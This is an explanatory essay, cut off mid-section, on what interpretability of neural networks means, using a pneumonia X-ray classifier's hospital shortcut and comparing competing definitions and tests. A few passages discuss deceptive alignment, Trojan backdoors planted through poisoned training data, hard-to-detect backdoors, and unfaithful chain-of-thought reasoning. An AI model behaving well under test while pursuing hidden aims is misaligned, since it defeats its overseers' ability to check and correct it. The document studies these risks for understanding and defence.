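# What interpretability is, and what counts as a successful explanation of a neural network

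## Why a network whose every number is known still needs explaining

Interpretability is the attempt to make machine-learning systems and their decisions understandable. Researchers define the field in competing ways, some much narrower than this. Most of their work concerns artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's image recognition, chatbots and much medical imaging software.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a probability for each of several diagnoses. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where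 f is the rule. The multipliers w and the constant b are the network's weights, or parameters, and the result a is an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They start from random values, or from the weights of an earlier network, run the network on examples whose correct answers they know, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network can do the task. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

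### A classifier that recognises the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from both sites and on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sites and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

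Much of the difference comes from a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gets an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the films without it. In roughly 73% of pairs of one film with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia film comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same place, and the rule is right half the time.

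The hospital is also easy to identify from a film. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it named the right institution for more than 99.9% of the films from the two sites. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify the source. The problem persists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that told four public collections of chest films apart almost perfectly from the pixels alone, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

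In the extreme case of this failure, a classifier would learn to recognize the hospital and not the disease. The real network must have learned something else as well, because it scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 among NIH films alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

### What the full list of numbers leaves out

The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters. Zech and colleagues could have printed them all, along with every activation for any film, and nobody could have found the metal token in the printout. They were similarly surprised within Mount Sinai, where a network separated emergency-department films from inpatient films with 100% accuracy. They discovered only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the system stored one department's films with inverted colours.

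*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can measure every connection in a circuit. It notes that researchers can already do this for artificial networks, and can also record their full training history, but still lack a meaningful understanding of them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines, but that nobody can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at its weights.

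Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, give two reasons why the complete description doesn't help. The calculation has too many steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time, and people cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything they recognise in the data. Unlimited time would solve only the first problem. A reader who worked through all seven million parameters would still have only a list of multiplications, with no reference to hospitals.

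People seem to want a shorter description in familiar terms, but it is unclear how often one exists. Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody knows a comparably short recipe for Go. They suspect that networks doing rich tasks resemble Go, because the world the networks learn from is full of particulars that no rule can summarise. They also doubt an analogy that some neuroscientists draw between the brain and a gas, in which temperature and pressure summarise the states of countless atoms. The atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes a slightly more hopeful view, that a satisfying description is not guaranteed but it is reasonable to expect something more compressed than a list of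 all the weights and activity values.

Interpretability has had some small successes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face). Researchers later worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. This is a real explanation, and it is far shorter than the weights. Unlike pneumonia, however, modular addition already has a compact mathematical theory.

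### What an explanation answers

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The explanation has two parts, the fact that the question presupposes, which philosophers call the explanandum, and the answer. An answer to the question of how something happened also counts as an explanation. In both cases, we can judge the answer only if we know which fact it was supposed to explain.

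Miller's main finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, even if they don't state the alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether every scientific explanation makes such a comparison, but it clearly matters for the X-ray classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a Mount Sinai film a high score. The hospital explains why that film scored higher than an NIH film showing similar lungs, but not why it scored higher than another film from Mount Sinai. That difference has to come from the lungs, the department, or something nobody has thought of yet.

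### Four things one might want explained

The simplest request is to explain a single output, such as why this film got this score. One way to find out is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or an activation to see what happens. For example, we can paint over the metal token, run the network again, and see whether the score falls. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a more elaborate intervention, in which a generative model adds one disease to an X-ray of a healthy chest. In every diagnostic model the researchers tested, this also shifted the predictions for the other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Some chest diseases do occur together, so not every such shift is a mistake, but the change in the hernia prediction is hard to justify.

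Explaining a general behaviour, by contrast, means explaining a pattern over many films, such as the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. "The network raises its scores for hospitals with a lot of pneumonia" is a good explanation of that drop, but it may be the wrong one for a particular NIH film with an obvious infection. Sharkey and colleagues see this difference in the history of the field, where researchers first asked why a model made a particular decision and later asked how a model solves a whole class of problems.

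We can also ask what a part of a network does. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network that cuts each image into 196 patches and contains 144 attention heads, components that control which patches feed into the next step. On 62% of 200 chest films, one head attended more to the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, than to the lungs. When the researchers filled in that corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on those films and did not rise on the other films.

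That is decent evidence about what attracts the head, but weak evidence about diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a version trained to diagnose, the predicted label changed on 10 of 200 films, and no more often on the films where the head had favoured the corner. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. The result fits equally well with the possibility that the diagnosis never depended on the head. There is some reason to take that possibility seriously, because they first found the head in a network trained on ordinary images rather than X-rays.

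Finally, one can ask how training produced the model. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, all with pneumonia in 5% of patients, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals' films and 0.641 on Indiana's. So the network learned its shortcut from the imbalance, and Zech and colleagues established this without examining its weights. Lillicrap and Kording think explanations of this sort are the most promising. But a doctor can't use them to predict which films the finished classifier will get wrong.

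Choosing what to explain is separate from choosing where to look for the explanation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, to training examples or to components inside the network. The same high score could be due to the token on the film, a head that responds to tokens and a lopsided training set, all at once.

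### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained 17 probes at successive depths of a chest X-ray model to detect a collapsed lung. The probes' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block, and after that it varied both with the disease and with the presence of a chest drain, which is used to treat it. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a shortcut, but cautiously, because they found drains in X-rays whose automatic labels recorded none. Even with accurate labels, a probe can show only that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it.

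Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero. Patching means overwriting its activations with ones recorded on a different input. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from an NIH film into a run on a Mount Sinai film and see how the score changes. Both are interventions, and researchers disagree about how much they prove. A circuit is a group of components in a network, together with the connections between them, to which researchers attribute one identifiable behaviour, such as detecting the token and raising the score.

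Researchers use the word feature for a property or concept that a network represents in its activations. Single units often respond to several unrelated features, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to get round this by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few candidate features from a large learned set. A steering vector is a direction, written as a list of numbers, that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. A self-explanation is a language model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasoning models wrote out did not entirely match how they reached their answers.

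### Three demands that can come apart

People who judge explanations of networks want them to help someone predict what the model will do, name the causes at work inside it, and be readable. They disagree about which of these requirements are essential.

An explanation can meet the demand for prediction without meeting the others. Suppose engineers train a second network to imitate the X-ray classifier until the two agree on every film. The copy predicts the classifier perfectly, but it may reach its answers by different steps, so it doesn't identify what causes the original's answers. It also consists of several million more numbers that nobody can interpret.

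A single ablation can do the reverse. Suppose a careful experiment shows that zeroing one activation in the fortieth layer lowers the pneumonia score on one film. The activation is a real cause of that score, but nobody knows what it represents, and the finding doesn't help predict the score on the next film.

Readability is the easiest quality for an explanation to achieve. Any doctor can understand "The classifier reported pneumonia because of the cloudy area in the left lung." But if the classifier was responding to the token in the corner of the X-ray, that explanation gives the wrong cause, and a doctor who believes it will expect the same score when the patient has the next X-ray at a different hospital.

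## Definitions of interpretability, from the broadest to the narrowest

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, once proposed calling a method an interpretability tool if "something novel about a system can be better predicted or described" by using it. This definition is about as broad as any on offer, since it covers both a test score and a complete account of a network's wiring. Casper (2023) gives it in *EIS II*, a post in a series on interpretability for engineers, but says in the same paragraph that he no longer cares about any particular definition, though he still finds this one acceptable. It is still a useful starting point because most of the narrower definitions add something it leaves out.

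### What the broad definition lets in

Casper defines a kind of tool, while many others define a quality that some models have and others lack. For example, the wiki page *Interpretability (ML & AI)* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes interpretability as the ability of a system's inner workings "to be understood by humans or other outside observers". People who use this kind of definition have to decide which models have the ability, and researchers have argued about that for years. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) already questioned the common assertion that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field still split between people who think researchers can explain only models designed for the purpose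 and people who think they can explain black boxes too. Casper's definition avoids this dispute. It also allows a better tool to improve people's understanding of a network whose weights haven't changed, which seems right.

The word "novel" rules out methods that tell people only what they already know, but Casper doesn't say who has to find the information new. It can't be everyone, because then a tool would stop being an interpretability tool as soon as somebody published what it had found. If it is the user, a model's documentation counts as an interpretability tool for anyone who hasn't read it, which is odd but perhaps harmless.

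Tests with planted faults are a harder case. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, an AI safety podcast host, Casper discusses a benchmark built on Trojans, hidden weaknesses that an attacker puts into a network by tampering with its training data. Researchers who plant a Trojan learn nothing new about the network when a tool finds it. The tool should still count, and the word "can" in the definition allows for this because someone who didn't know about the Trojan could have learned of it from the tool. So the most sensible reading is probably "new to a person who starts with what users ordinarily know".

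The definition also depends on what "better" means, and Casper doesn't say whether a description improves by being more accurate, shorter or more familiar. A printout of the X-ray classifier's seven million parameters shouldn't count as a better description, even though it is new to almost everybody and describes the network completely.

The "or" in this definition lets a finding qualify by either predicting a network's behavior or describing the network. A known bias in the training data may help someone predict a model's mistakes while describing nothing inside the model. The discovery that engineers can delete 90% of a network's weights and lose only 2% of its performance describes the network, but it doesn't help anyone predict which inputs the network will get wrong. If the definition used "and" instead, neither finding would qualify, and many circuit analyses would fail too. The drawback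 of "or" is that predictions are much easier to score than descriptions, so a vague description may qualify. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that without discipline, pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of judging ideas by their practical consequences, "can become an excuse for vagueness" when researchers claim success on easy measures and avoid harder questions.

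Few others seem to have adopted Casper's wording, and he has since joined Sharkey and many others in writing a review that uses a narrower definition. It defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the review may not reflect each author's own view. The definition still contains an "or", but it no longer covers a person who predicts a model's mistakes from its training data alone.

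Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, come closer to the spirit of the original definition. They count any work that "aims to explain or analyze an AI model" as interpretability-oriented, which is nearly as broad. They propose to judge such work by whether it is actionable, meaning that it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability research. Work that fails this test still counts as interpretability-oriented.

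### Alice, Bob and the single grading curve

Casper lost interest in definitions because of an argument about engineering, which he introduces with a parable based on a real event. In 2015, users found that one of Google's image-recognition systems often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix the system.

Alice is a very skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, which means she studies the computations inside neural networks. She finds a set of neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, develops a detailed hypothesis, and publishes it with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is imperfect, and the edited model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices a striking lack of Black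 people. He suggests more representative data and has the model retrained, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

Casper made up the outcome, so the parable isn't evidence of how often Bob would beat Alice. It illustrates that a sophisticated analysis can do worse than a simple one, which is all Casper claims for it. Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla, as one reader pointed out under the post.

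Bob's remedy also depends on being able to get better data. Zech and colleagues could balance their training sets because both hospitals had films with and without pneumonia. If every sick patient had come from one hospital and every healthy one from the other, balancing the sets would have required moving patients between hospitals.

The argument behind the parable starts from the claim that interpretability is a means to an end. People want to understand a model so that they can design it better, repair it or decide whether to use it. Many other methods serve that end. Casper lists five findings that someone might report about a model:

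- It handles 85% of the data correctly.
- A particular disturbance to a particular input makes it fail.
- It loses only 2% of its performance without 90% of its weights.
- Its dataset has a certain bias, so the model probably has it too.
- A circuit of certain neurons and weights seems to be responsible for some behaviour.

He regards all five as the same type of thing, valuable if they help someone learn or do what they wanted. If the methods have the same purpose, we should judge them by the same standard. When Alice and Bob are both trying to fix the labels, we should judge their methods by how well they fix them.

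The claim about ends is true of engineers but not of everyone. Sharkey and colleagues hope that people can learn about protein folding from the networks that predict it, and for a biologist that knowledge could be the goal. Casper grants this in the interview with Filan, saying that he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks are useless and that he only emphasises them less.

His claim that the methods are "entirely fungible", or freely interchangeable, is too strong. Testing the X-ray classifier in Indiana showed that it did worse there, but more such tests would not have identified the metal token in the corner of the film. The case for equal grading, however, requires only that two methods can sometimes be used for the same job.

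### Krishnan's case against the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan had made a related argument in a 2020 paper, *Against Interpretability*, which Casper quotes. Krishnan first complains that the word has no clear meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, explains that an algorithm is supposed to be interpretable if people can understand it, but that could mean understanding its prediction, the workings that produced the prediction, or the reasons that would justify it.

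A causal account of a network's output can differ a great deal from a reason to accept that output. Krishnan compares giving such an account to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks why you gave an answer. The description might be completely correct and still give nobody a reason to accept the answer.

Casper borrows the paper's argument about purposes. People usually ask for interpretability because they want something else, such as assurance that a lender doesn't discriminate. Krishnan says that insisting on interpretability is then "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare the lender's decisions across groups of applicants without knowing how the algorithm works. Krishnan recommends that people state their aims directly when possible and stay open to any method that achieves them. The paper is more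 cautious than its title. As Pedeferri notes, Krishnan says that it "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

The two halves of this argument matter to different people. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm wants a justification, and a causal account may not help them. An engineer who wants to know which part of the model to change needs a causal account, so the point about firing neurons is a weak objection to Alice. The stronger objection is that she could have fixed the labels more easily another way.

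### Objections to so broad a definition

One objection to Casper's definition is that it covers nearly everything people do with a trained model. A reader of the post asked for examples of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) that would not be interpretability research. Casper answered that he saw few examples that weren't interchangeable with it, though he thought most work on outer alignment (choosing the right training objective) was different enough. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues had already noted in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) that if interpreting data means extracting information from it, then interpretability hardly differs from data science and applied statistics.

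In the post, Casper asks whether calculating performance on a test set is the same thing as interpretability, and answers "Pretty much." He thinks a narrower term would be arbitrary and would discourage people from considering other methods. His broad definition suits a team with a broken model, but it is less useful to anyone who needs the word to exclude something. For example, if a hospital's contract required the supplier of a classifier to provide interpretability tools, the supplier could comply under Casper's definition by reporting an accuracy figure.

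The objection about deception is more serious. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing but pursues other aims once it gets the chance. Bob's approach may not help, because by assumption the bad behaviour appears only on inputs that nobody has tried. A trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one might give identical answers on every available test and differ only internally. If only mechanistic methods can tell the two models apart, that is a good reason to give those methods their own category.

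One of Casper's two replies is that AI could do great harm in many ways that don't involve deception. He treats deceptive alignment as a subset of inner alignment failures, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers were training it towards. Inner alignment failures are a subset of alignment failures, which are a subset of safety failures. This is a fair point about how to divide up research effort, but it doesn't answer the objection as it applies to deception.

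His other reply is that mechanistic methods are not uniquely useful even there. In the interview with Filan, he names latent adversarial training as an alternative, in which developers disturb a network's internal activations and train it to behave well despite the disturbance. But he also says that mechanistic tools and latent adversarial training are "uniquely equipped" to handle deceptive alignment. Both work on the inside of the network, and together they are a much smaller group than all the methods that describe or predict what a network does. The objection therefore seems about half right. Methods that use a model's internals do differ from methods that don't, but mechanistic analysis is not the only method that uses them.

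Access to the internals doesn't guarantee success either. Filan mentions a theoretical result that, in the worst case, someone can plant a backdoor in a network with only two layers, and finding it is as hard as solving a computationally difficult graph problem, even with access to all the weights.

Another reader of Casper's post defended judging new interpretability methods by an easier standard. The reader wrote that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every way except their theoretical promise, and that people judged them separately. Electric cars still have their own racing series. Most people are now impressed by them, so perhaps new interpretability methods deserve some patience too. The reader conceded that selling cars to consumers is quite different from helping engineers. The example also benefits from hindsight, since few people remember the technologies that received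 the same patience and failed.

Casper told Filan that the field needs a mix of exploratory and applied work, but that most interpretability research in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding. He said it is hard to know whether such research is making progress until somebody applies it. People had been making similar promises since about 2017, he said, and in 2023 he could not point to any remarkable progress from the basic science.

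Orgad and colleagues share his emphasis on practice but still call exploratory work "imperative". They cite a 2021 analysis that treated certain layers of a language model as a memory from which the model retrieves information. The analysis recommended no specific action, but it helped to motivate later methods for editing the information stored in a model. So it makes sense to be lenient when deciding whether to continue a line of research, although a hospital choosing between two ways of checking its classifier has no reason to be lenient with either.

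### Understandable to a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Researchers still use definitions of this kind, and Madsen and colleagues describe the field in nearly the same words. This definition excludes a method that predicts a classifier's outputs perfectly but in a form that nobody can understand.

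However, Krishnan's question still applies, because Doshi-Velez and Kim specify an audience but not quite what it should understand. They concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Statements about the training data and about the fortieth layer could both count as explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim are clearer about when people need explanations at all, and their account answers Krishnan, whose paper appeared three years later. They agree that interpretability may be unnecessary where people can state exactly what they want. Researchers on fairness and privacy, for example, have written formal criteria and made rapid progress without it. Systems that sort letters by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding don't need explanations either, because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and used the systems long enough to trust them.

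The need for interpretability arises when nobody can write down the whole problem, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may guard against the kinds of discrimination it has thought of and overlook another. A medical system may choose treatments that control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to them. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and calculate with it, but they can't do that for a consideration that never occurred to them.

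Krishnan's advice to name the end and accept any means works only when somebody can name the end. Before Zech and colleagues looked at the films from the emergency department, probably nobody would have written "must not depend on inverted colours" into the requirements for a pneumonia classifier. Testing against incomplete requirements won't catch what they leave out, but this doesn't show that an explanation will.

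### Learning about the world through a model

Murdoch and colleagues also have an audience in mind, but they want it to understand the world rather than the network. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data". For instance, people might use a network to learn what distinguishes a lung with pneumonia from a healthy one.

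They judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, which researchers normally measure on a test set. The name can be confusing here, because it refers to how well the model predicts the world, not how well an explanation predicts the model. Descriptive accuracy is how correctly an interpretation describes what the model has learned, whether or not the model is right about the world. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience has chosen. In genomics, they say, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though the interpretations should be consistent with each other.

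The X-ray classifier shows why the two kinds of accuracy have to be separate. The explanation that the network scores films partly by hospital may have high descriptive accuracy, but it is worthless as a discovery about pneumonia, because what the network has learned here is about two hospitals, not lungs. The explanation is still very relevant to an engineer auditing the network, and Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit.

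They expect the two accuracies to conflict fairly often. A simple model is easy to describe correctly but may fit complicated data badly, while a complex network usually fits images well but is hard to describe. They also require stability, which the other definitions do not. If a model changes dramatically when trained on slightly less of the same data, nobody should trust an interpretation of it.

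Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether altering one thing would change another. The relationships a model learns from data are usually correlations, but researchers can still look for causes inside the network. The metal token, for example, can be a cause of the network's score without causing pneumonia.

### Definitions that require looking inside

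In 2025 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks used "interpretability" to mean "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". This definition excludes a probe used only as a classifier, because its users don't need to understand what it detects. For example, a hospital could train a probe on the X-ray network's activations to flag films from Mount Sinai, and act on the flags without anyone asking what the probe had picked up. The definition also excludes monitoring a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, because that text is output rather than internal computation.

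Under this definition, whether a method counts depends on what people do with it. The same probe qualifies if a researcher uses it to find where in the network the two hospitals become distinguishable, and then acts on that knowledge. Marks drew the line here to pick out problems where interpretability might beat ordinary training, and a definition that included test scores would not have helped with that. Casper would presumably object that this means choosing a tool first and then looking for a use for it, and Marks agrees that it is a somewhat odd way to proceed.

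Definitions of mechanistic interpretability are narrower still. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found in *Mechanistic?* that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. Some use it only for work that makes causal claims. Others use it for any study of a model's internals, which is roughly what Casper means in the interview with Filan. It can also refer to a particular movement of researchers, whatever their methods, and some now use it for the entire field of interpretability.

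In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose defining a mechanistic explanation by its properties rather than by who produced it. Under their definition, it must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A chatbot adds software that chooses a token and may also search the web or call on other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this combination a system. They class most capability tests as system-level, because the results depend heavily on prompts and tools, and they class chain-of-thought reading as system-level too.

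Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition reflects the history of the field more than logic. Someone could trace causes through a whole system, but researchers happened to settle on models. The restriction is also significant because people actually deal with systems. They acknowledge that analyzing individual AI agents may not explain how a group of them behaves, much as studying single birds may not explain a flock.

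An ontic explanation refers to real entities within the model, whereas an epistemic explanation may use convenient simplifications to help people understand or predict something. As an example of an epistemic explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research that explains networks through the hypothetical "efficiency" of their circuits. The requirement that explanations be ontic is the hardest condition to apply. Weights and activations clearly exist, but it is less obvious that features do, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit and then discover. Researchers who disagree about a proposed feature often disagree about whether it is real or merely useful, and requiring explanations to refer to real entities doesn't resolve that disagreement.

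A causal-mechanistic explanation must follow the process step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with statistical explanation, in which X helps to explain Y whenever P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y), meaning that learning X changes the probability of Y. Under the statistical definition, the hospital where an X-ray was taken helps to explain pneumonia, because the disease was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones, even though neither hospital's X-ray machine causes pneumonia.

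They also rule out explanations by purpose, such as "this attention head is there to find text", and explanations by general law, such as "networks trained on unbalanced data learn shortcuts". All of these may be true and useful, but they don't give the steps. Even a well-run ablation doesn't qualify, because it identifies one cause but not what happens between that cause and the output. Taken strictly, the ban on gaps would be very hard to meet for any large model.

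*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions, an idea associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. Suppose someone claims that one head detects the metal token and that the network relies on this head to raise the pneumonia score. Switching off the head should then lower the score on films with the token and barely change it on others. If the score never changes, the claim is wrong. For Casper, prediction was enough by itself, but here it is one of four requirements.

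None of the four conditions mentions a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do want explanations that people can understand and whose steps match the model's own. But a correct causal account ten thousand pages long could meet their conditions and still fail Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. The narrower definitions therefore don't fit entirely within the broader ones. Mechanistic interpretability would include some things that other people would refuse to call interpretable at all.

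### Six cases

The table applies five of these definitions to six cases. Some of the verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions. Casper accepts the test score, the adversarial example (an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong), the dataset bias and the circuit. Marks rejects the probe and the chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign chain-of-thought reading to the system. The remaining verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and some are open to dispute.

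| Case | Casper | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Murdoch and colleagues | Marks | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set accuracy | Yes | No: it measures performance and explains nothing | No: it checks the model before anyone interprets it | No | No: it gives no mechanism |
| Adversarial example | Yes | Only if a person can see what fooled the model | Only if it reveals a learned relationship that matters to the audience | No, unless someone built it by understanding the internals | No: it shows a failure but not the steps |
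| Known dataset bias | Yes, if it tells the user something new about the model | Yes, if it explains the model's errors to someone | No: the knowledge came straight from the data, without a model | No | No: the cause lies outside the model |
| Probe used as a black-box classifier | Yes, if it predicts something new | Doubtful: it gives a readable label but no explanation | Doubtful, for the same reason | No | No: it relies on a correlation |
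| Reading a chain of thought | Yes, if it helps prediction or description | Yes | Only if the text matches what the model learned | No | No: it concerns the system |
| Circuit analysis | Yes | Only if a person can follow it | Only if it yields relevant knowledge about the domain | Yes, if people understand it and use it | Yes, if it leaves no gaps and is testable |

Adversarial examples are the case most likely to change columns as tools improve. Casper tells Filan that early adversarial patches for images were strange patterns that people found very hard to interpret. Newer methods use image generators to produce alterations that people can recognise.

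Filan gives a clearer case from Go. Researchers trained a program to beat the best Go-playing systems. It was otherwise a poor player that a beginner could beat after a day or two of lessons. But a decent human player could watch what it did and copy the winning strategy, which Filan takes as a good sign that people had understood something about the defeated systems. Nobody needed to look at the weights, so this doesn't count as interpretability under the definitions of Marks and of Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

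Much of the disagreement in the table is only about words. Whether Bob's new data fixes the labels doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. If two researchers agree about what a probe detects, how reliably it does so and what they should do about it, it doesn't matter whether one of them calls it interpretability. On the dispute over mechanistic methods, Casper similarly says that definitions don't matter much as long as people are clear and not short-sighted.

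The choice of definition matters when people demand interpretability. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim expected new European Union rules to give people a "right to explanation" by 2018 when algorithms made decisions that significantly affected them. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm would learn little from its test score and probably not much more from a circuit diagram. Whether either one satisfies such a rule depends on what lawmakers mean by an explanation, and it would be better to settle that before companies start providing whichever is cheaper.

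Vocabulary also affects which researchers read each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the several meanings of "mechanistic" to a divide between two communities, one rooted in language-processing research and a newer one that uses the word as its name. Casper tells Filan that AI safety researchers were writing about polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, while others had been studying a very similar problem for longer under the name disentanglement. He thinks the different names helped to isolate the two groups, though he says that approaching a problem in two ways can sometimes be productive.

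The biggest practical risk is that researchers will let their definition of interpretability determine which methods they compare. Those who define the field as the study of internals may compare one internal method with another but never with retraining on better data, which is the mistake that Casper's parable warns against. Researchers can hold a narrow definition without making this mistake. Marks excludes most of what Casper includes, but still advises people who want to fix a model to try better data and better supervision of its behaviour before they turn to interpretability.

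## Explanations judged by whether they help predict the model

Prediction is the easiest to test of the three demands people make of explanations. Researchers give an observer the explanation, ask what the model will do, and count the correct answers. They call the result simulatability. The observer can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model instead.

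The observer has to predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a study that had people use explanations to identify birds, and scored their identifications separately from their predictions of the model's answer. Someone can name the bird correctly but fail to predict that the model will get it wrong, or can predict the model's mistake without knowing the bird.

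### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. Researchers apply the same idea to smaller and larger targets, for example by checking whether a feature's label predicts its activations, or by estimating a model's overall accuracy from its structure.

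*WeNLEX* (2026) uses forward simulation on a chest X-ray classifier. A second model, CheXagent, takes the place of the human reader and predicts which labels the classifier gave. It does this from the image alone, from the written explanation alone, and from both.

A weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation can reveal the model's output. An observer who reads "the cloudy area in the left lung indicates pneumonia" can predict that the classifier reported pneumonia without understanding the classifier. The explanation would get a perfect score even if the classifier had responded to the metal token in the corner of the film.

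The counterfactual version is harder to pass this way. Suppose the changed input is the same film with the token painted over. An observer who believes the explanation about the lung will expect the same score, and will be wrong if the token was responsible for the original score.

### Counting only what the explanation adds

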